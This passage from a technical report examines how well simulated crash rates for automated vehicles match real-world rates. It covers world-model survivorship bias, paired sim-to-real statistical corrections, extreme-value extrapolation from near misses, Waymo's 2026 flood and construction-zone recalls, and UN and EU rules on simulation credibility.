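The estimate is therefore right only if rendering errors don't change the failure rate, or if their effects happen to cancel. Suppose the true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 episodes, and all the crashes come from hard cut-ins. If blurred images make the software brake late and crash in twice as many cut-ins, the estimate doubles. It also doubles if the renderer produces a false obstacle that causes a crash in 1 in 100,000 ordinary episodes. A reviewer who watched 1,000 ordinary videos would have a 1% chance of seeing that fault.

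Video models don't always follow the requested layout exactly. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a November preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests a video model that draws each road user inside a moving box. The researchers shifted the boxes sideways from their recorded positions and measured how far the generated road users moved. For each metre a box moved, vehicles moved about 0.96 metres and pedestrians about 0.84. A pedestrian who should step two metres to the side would therefore end up about 30 centimetres short, which could turn a collision into a near miss.

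Discarding bad images also changes the estimate. Theocharous and colleagues chose attacking vehicles that the original cameras had captured from enough angles, and rejected 71 of the 259 scenes they had selected for rendering. This makes sense for training data, but in a crash-rate test, the tester would not know whether the vehicle would have crashed in the discarded episodes. If those episodes made up 0.1% of ordinary traffic, the uncertainty in the crash rate would be 100 times as large as a crash rate of 0.00001.

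### Collisions that disappear

A video model can also change how a dangerous situation ends. Public driving datasets contain almost no crashes, because the drivers who recorded them resolved nearly every conflict in time. Nearly all the dangerous situations in the model's training data therefore end safely, which the Wisconsin researchers call survivorship bias.

To measure it, they took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents involving the car with the camera. They gave each model one frame and the car's recorded path, but not the future movements of other road users. They started the prediction at four points, from 2 seconds to 0.5 seconds before impact, and judged by eye whether the generated video showed a collision.

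The team compared its own model, trained partly on accident videos, with two existing driving world models, Vista and GEM. As a control, all three models also continued ordinary clips from the same accident collection.

| Model | Collisions generated 0.5 seconds before a real one (100 scenes) | Collisions generated in ordinary clips from the same source (50 clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
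| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Wisconsin model | 86% | 8% |

Vista and GEM most often failed by making the car with the camera leave its specified path, for example by stopping. In another type of failure, the other vehicle kept pace with the car or the scene froze, so the gap between them never closed. These two types of failure accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In one case, Vista made a van disappear just before impact.

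In a closed-loop test, the effect of such errors depends on how the tester detects crashes. If the tester looks for collisions in the generated video, they will miss a crash with a van that has disappeared, and the estimate is too low. If the simulator tracks the van's position separately, the software may drive into a van that no longer appears in the camera images, and the estimate may be too high.

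Vista and GEM may have scored low partly because the footage was unfamiliar to them, whereas the Wisconsin model had trained on other videos from the same collection. But the Wisconsin model didn't simply associate that footage with accidents, since it generated collisions in 86% of the crash scenes and only 8% of the ordinary clips. On 100 ordinary clips from nuScenes, no model generated collisions in more than 1%. A harder test would use near misses, where a model has to distinguish a situation that ends in a crash from one that only looks as if it will.

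*ReSim*, by Yang, Chitta and colleagues, describes a related weakness in world models trained only on expert driving, which are poor at representing hazardous driving by the car itself. This matters in a safety test because the driving software may do something that no expert driver in the recordings did.

### Why accident footage does not give natural frequencies

Adding accident videos to the training set teaches a model what collisions look like, but it also changes the probability the model assigns to them. About 40% of the roughly 15,600 distinct clips in the Wisconsin training set show crashes. The team also repeated clips of turns five times because most driving is straight. In the final mix, 51% of the clips came from the accident collection and 49% from nuScenes.

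Suppose a certain kind of close cut-in ends in a crash once in 1,000 times on real roads. If the training set has 500 videos of it ending in a crash and 500 of it ending safely, the model learns that half of these cut-ins end in crashes. This balance helps the model recognise an imminent collision, but it makes the model's crash rate for these cut-ins 500 times too high.

A tester could correct for this by giving each generated crash a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each safe outcome a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2. But this requires knowing the real crash frequency of 1 in 1,000, which is nearly the quantity the tester is trying to estimate. The weights would also differ for every kind of situation, and a collection of accident videos doesn't include a count of similar situations that ended safely.

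The 8% false-collision rate is low for a model that has to recognise danger, but for clips a few seconds long it is hundreds of thousands of times Michigan's average crash rate. The 2% rate for Vista and GEM, one clip in 50, would also be far too high if it held in a larger sample. A model can therefore miss most imminent collisions and still generate too many collisions in ordinary driving.

Commercial world models may have similar distortions. Lucia reports that Baidu trained Apollo World on more than a billion "high-value" frames, which suggests that the company selected them for their usefulness. X-World's developers adjusted their training data partly based on the model's performance. Such choices can improve a generator, but its output won't necessarily match how often events occur in ordinary traffic.

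The Wisconsin team built its model to help a car choose between possible actions, where recognising danger matters more than knowing how often it occurs. In six trials with a pedestrian dummy, the model selected braking at all 30 moments when the dummy was crossing, while Vista did so at nine. The model also selected braking unnecessarily at three of 30 moments before the crossing began. Occasional unnecessary braking is a minor drawback when a car is choosing an action, but the same tendency to predict collisions would distort an estimate of the crash rate.

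## How can a simulated crash rate be checked against the road?

A tester can check a simulated crash rate by repeating some of the tests with a real car, by comparing simulated near misses with real ones, and by studying what goes wrong in deployed fleets. These checks detect different errors, and none of them can quickly confirm a very low crash rate.

### Three sources of error

As before, p(x) is the probability of traffic episode x in the traffic model. Let r(x) be its probability on the road, g(x) the chance that the simulated vehicle crashes in it, and f(x) the chance that the real one does. The total error of an estimate μ̂ is then

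μ̂ − Σ r(x)f(x) = [μ̂ − Σ p(x)g(x)] + Σ [p(x) − r(x)]g(x) + Σ r(x)[g(x) − f(x)].

The error in a simulated crash rate has three parts: sampling error, traffic-model error, and error from the simulated sensors and vehicle dynamics, such as brakes that grip better than real ones.

Suppose hard cut-ins cause all crashes. On the road, 1 in 10,000 episodes has a hard cut-in and the car crashes in 10% of those, which gives 10 crashes per million episodes. In the simulator, 1 in 20,000 episodes has one and the car crashes in 6% of those, which gives 3 per million. A simulator test of limited length happens to give an estimate of 3.3 per million.

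| Source of error | Calculation | Crashes per million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.3 − 3 | +0.3 |
| Traffic model | (0.00005 − 0.0001) × 0.06 | −3 |
| Sensors and vehicle dynamics | 0.0001 × (0.06 − 0.1) | −4 |

Running more episodes reduces only the sampling error. A hundred times as many would typically make that error ten times smaller, but the estimate would still be about 7 crashes per million too low.

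The errors can also cancel. If the simulated car crashed in 20% of cut-ins instead of 6%, the simulator would give exactly 10 crashes per million, even though both its traffic and its car were wrong. A match between total crash rates is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate.

### Correcting many simulations with a few real tests

Paired tests measure the simulator's error directly. The tester runs a real test, recreates the same scene in the simulator, and compares the results. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of these pairs to correct a much larger number of simulations. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robot arms. Let Yᵢ be the real result of test i, Gᵢ its simulated result, and G′ⱼ the result of an extra simulation without a real counterpart. The estimate is

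μ̂ = (1/N) Σ G′ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Gᵢ).

The first term is the simulator's average over N extra runs. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between the real and simulated results over n pairs. The sum is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, provided both sets of scenes are random samples of the real conditions.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a car brakes hard on a certain route. In 100 paired drives, the real car brakes hard 15 times and the simulated car 10 times. In 10,000 extra simulated drives, the simulated car brakes hard 12% of the time. The rectifier is the difference between the two paired rates, 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points. Adding it to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%.

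The precision of this estimate depends on whether the real and simulated cars brake hard in the same drives. The 100 real drives alone would give a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If 9 of the 10 simulated events match real ones, adding the simulations lowers the standard error to 2.6 points, about as much as 86 extra real drives would. If only 2 of the 10 match, the standard error rises to 4.6 points, and the tester would do better to use the real drives alone.

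Control variates avoid this loss by multiplying every simulated result by a factor β, which can be small when the simulator is a poor guide. For the best β, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the variance of the estimate is

(Var(Y)/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, 0.5 removes 25%, and 0.1 removes only 1%.

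### Results in driving and robotics

Luo and colleagues compared real drives with simulations that reconstructed the same scenes and ran the same driving software. They also tested a four-legged robot. Badithela and colleagues had a robot arm pick up toy kitchen items.

| Experiment | Paired tests | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | Variance 83% lower |
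| Robot arm, single-task software | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general-purpose software | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| The same, without the hardest starting position | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Four-legged robot: error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

In the driving experiment, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations gave as precise an estimate of the distance to the nearest vehicle as 807 real drives. But that distance probably depends mostly on how busy the road is, so a simulator that copies the scene can predict it well even if it can't predict a crash.

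For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the speed command. Training on 50 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62. They say the best resulting improvement is equivalent to running 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the pairs used for training. The variance fell by only 6%, about as much as it would from running 6% more real tests.

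*Sim2Val*'s control-variate method also doesn't guarantee that its confidence intervals reach their stated confidence level in small samples, as Badithela and colleagues point out. In their experiments, its intervals could contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grew. The intervals they propose have this guarantee, and stop shrinking once the real tests limit their precision.

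*X4Val* (2026) adds neural networks that use features of the front camera image to help predict a drive's outcome. It measures errors in the car's path three seconds ahead and, like the other driving experiment, doesn't measure crashes.

### Pairs without crashes

Paired tests are much less useful for rare crashes. If the crash rate is 0.00001 per episode, 1,000 real tests have a 99% chance of containing no crash. The simulated car will probably not crash in those scenes either, in which case every difference is zero and so is the rectifier. By the rule of three, 1,000 matching pairs only rule out, with 95% confidence, a disagreement rate above 0.3%, which is 300 times the crash rate.

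A very good simulator reduces the number of real tests needed, but not to a practical number. Suppose it reproduces nine out of ten real crashes and adds one false crash for every ten real ones. At a real crash rate of 10 per million episodes, real and simulated results then disagree in 2 episodes per million. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, the tester would need about 600,000 pairs of real and simulated tests, compared with 3 million real tests without a simulator.

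Luo and colleagues suggest an extension in which the tester instead chooses dangerous scenes for the pairs and weights the results. On a test track, 100 staged cut-ins might produce ten collisions with a soft dummy car, enough to compare g(x) with f(x) in that situation. These pairs would reveal errors in the simulated vehicle but not in the traffic model, because the tester decides how often the cut-ins happen.

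### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from one to the other. It is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in separate blocks of data approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised extreme value distribution. The method works like this:

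1. For each encounter between two vehicles, record the shortest time to collision.
2. Reverse its sign to get Z, so that the most dangerous encounters have the largest values and a crash has a value of zero.
3. Fit the curve P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − m)/σ]^(−1/ξ)), where m sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape of the tail.
4. Calculate P(Z ≥ 0), the probability of a crash per encounter.

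The result is very sensitive to ξ. These are the results for m = −3 seconds and σ = 0.3 seconds, using the curve's limit for ξ = 0:

| ξ | Time to collision in the most dangerous 1% of encounters | Crash probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Below 1.9 s | 0 |
| 0 | Below 1.6 s | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1 | Below 1.2 s | 1 in 1,000 |

A tester needs a lot of data to distinguish these curves, and the choice between them decides whether crashes are impossible or fairly common.

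*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies the method to sensor data from Waymo cars at six sites. It treats each pair of vehicles on conflicting paths as a block and estimates the crash risk over short periods, such as the next three seconds. The study compares the estimated and observed numbers of near misses, which tests the curve within the range of the data but not its extrapolation to crashes. According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues have since extended this approach to whole road corridors and to near misses with roadside infrastructure.

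A more serious objection is that near misses and crashes may have different causes. Most near misses might happen because the software detected the other car but braked late, and most crashes because it never detected the car at all. Suppose 1 in 1,000,000 encounters ends in a crash caused by late braking, and 1 in 100,000 ends in a crash caused by a detection failure. A data set of 10,000 encounters would probably contain no detection failures, so even a perfect fit to the late braking would give a crash rate one-eleventh of the true rate.

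Near misses are more dependable for comparing the simulator directly with the road. If encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision are half as common in the simulation as on the road, the simulator underestimates an important kind of danger, whatever the shape of the tail.

### Replaying drives and reconstructing crashes

Developers can also simulate one new software version on complete logs of past test drives. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes a method in which the developer uses these simulations to estimate how many collisions that version would have had and how severe they would have been, then compares the result with human drivers. The logs contain each situation as often as the test cars met it, so the developer doesn't have to model those frequencies. But once the new software drives differently from the old, the simulator has to predict how other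 road users would have responded.

Reconstructed crashes provide a more severe test. Engineers rebuild a real crash from the available evidence and replace one of the drivers with the driving software. This shows whether the software would have avoided that crash, but not which new crashes it would cause. If the software avoids 80 out of 100 human crashes but causes 30 that people would not have had, its total is 50 crashes, of which the reconstructions would reveal only 20.

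To check the simulator itself, the developer has to reconstruct real crashes of the same vehicle and software in it. If the simulated car crashes in 45 of 50 reconstructions, the simulator misses about a tenth of such crashes. The developer also needs to reconstruct a sample of ordinary drives to find out how often the simulated car crashes when the real one didn't.

A more direct check would compare a crash rate predicted before launch with the rate the fleet then records. The Michigan assessment of Autoware doesn't make this comparison. Liu and colleagues write that their physical tests were meant to show feasibility because resources were limited. Their real and simulated competence tests can't be compared directly either, because they used a Tesla on the track and Autoware in the simulator.

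A large fleet could now be used to check simulated rates of common crashes against real ones. At the rates implied by Waymo's published figures, a software release that drove 50 million miles would have about 34 injury crashes and 15 airbag crashes. The margins of error would be about 34% for injury crashes and 51% for airbag crashes. The injury-crash margin is small enough to show that a prediction of half the true rate is too low.

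### Waymo's 2026 recalls

Two recalls in 2026 show what a crash-rate estimate based only on traffic can leave out. The first concerned flooded roads. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026).

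Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. It restricted where and when its cars could drive in bad weather and changed their maps, but was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

The second recall covered 3,871 systems and concerned freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company stopped freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

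The traffic-only estimates from Michigan would not have included either failure, because floods and closed lanes have a probability of zero in the traffic models behind the NADE and D2RL. TeraSim can simulate roadworks, but only if someone specifies them.

Even a simulator that modeled floods might not have counted the San Antonio event as a crash, because it ended without a collision with another road user. The construction-zone filing doesn't mention any collisions either. A test that counts only crashes would score those drives as safe unless a worker or vehicle was in the way.

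The car detected the flood water but then responded wrongly, so better camera images alone would not have solved the problem. A simulator that gave the software a list of objects could have exposed the fault if the list had included deep water. Waymo's world model had generated a flooded cul-de-sac two months earlier, but that scene doesn't test how a car behaves on a 40 mph road.

The construction events also came in clusters, with 13 cars on three dates. One closed ramp can cause an error in every car that passes it, because all the cars run similar software. The usual confidence intervals assume independent episodes. If the 13 events amount to about three independent ones, the 1.96/√x margin rises from 54% to about 113%.

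Fleet crash statistics would not have exposed this problem either, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Engineers found the problem by reviewing individual events.

### What regulators ask for

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says it is built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the draft relied more on the safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

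Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence but must show that their virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, adds that the parallel global technical regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance measure. A low simulated crash rate is therefore neither required nor sufficient for approval.

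The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets out in more detail what makes a simulation credible. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a manufacturer must:

- justify how far simulated results may differ from real ones for the purpose of the test,
- identify the parameters that affect the results most,
- estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and calculate how it affects the results,
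- add safety margins that reflect this uncertainty.

The approval authority may carry out its own physical tests. An amendment in March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for automated parking but left these requirements unchanged.

The regulation also directs manufacturers to try to separate randomness, which they can't reduce, from uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge, which they can. Traffic-model and vehicle errors belong to the second kind. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches as one way to estimate them. For a crash rate, this could mean repeating the estimate with a second traffic model. If the two models give 3 and 9 crashes per million miles, a 10% sampling margin on either estimate leaves out most of the real uncertainty. But the manufacturer sets the required level of agreement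 with real data, so the rules don't guarantee any particular accuracy.

The regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an example of an acceptable risk. It would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show that a vehicle is this safe. The EU generally limits each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 cars would have to drive day and night for more than two years to reach that total.

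The JRC's guidance lists simulation as one acceptable way to assess the remaining risk. The manufacturer samples the details of each scenario, simulates them together with validated models of faults such as sensor noise, and weights each scenario by how often it occurs in real traffic. The guidance, which is voluntary, warns that the results depend on how accurate and complete the scenarios are, and recommends combining these results with qualitative arguments.

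This guidance comes closest to accepting an importance-sampled crash rate. It allows "structured or statistical sampling", so a manufacturer could sample dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic and correct for the difference with likelihood-ratio weights. The manufacturer would still have to justify the traffic frequencies and the simulator, and the estimate would be only one part of the evidence.

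In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government usually acts on defects after the vehicles are in use. The two recall reports describe events, faults and remedies but contain no estimated crash rate. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the US representative said the country intended to publish the draft global technical regulation for public comment.
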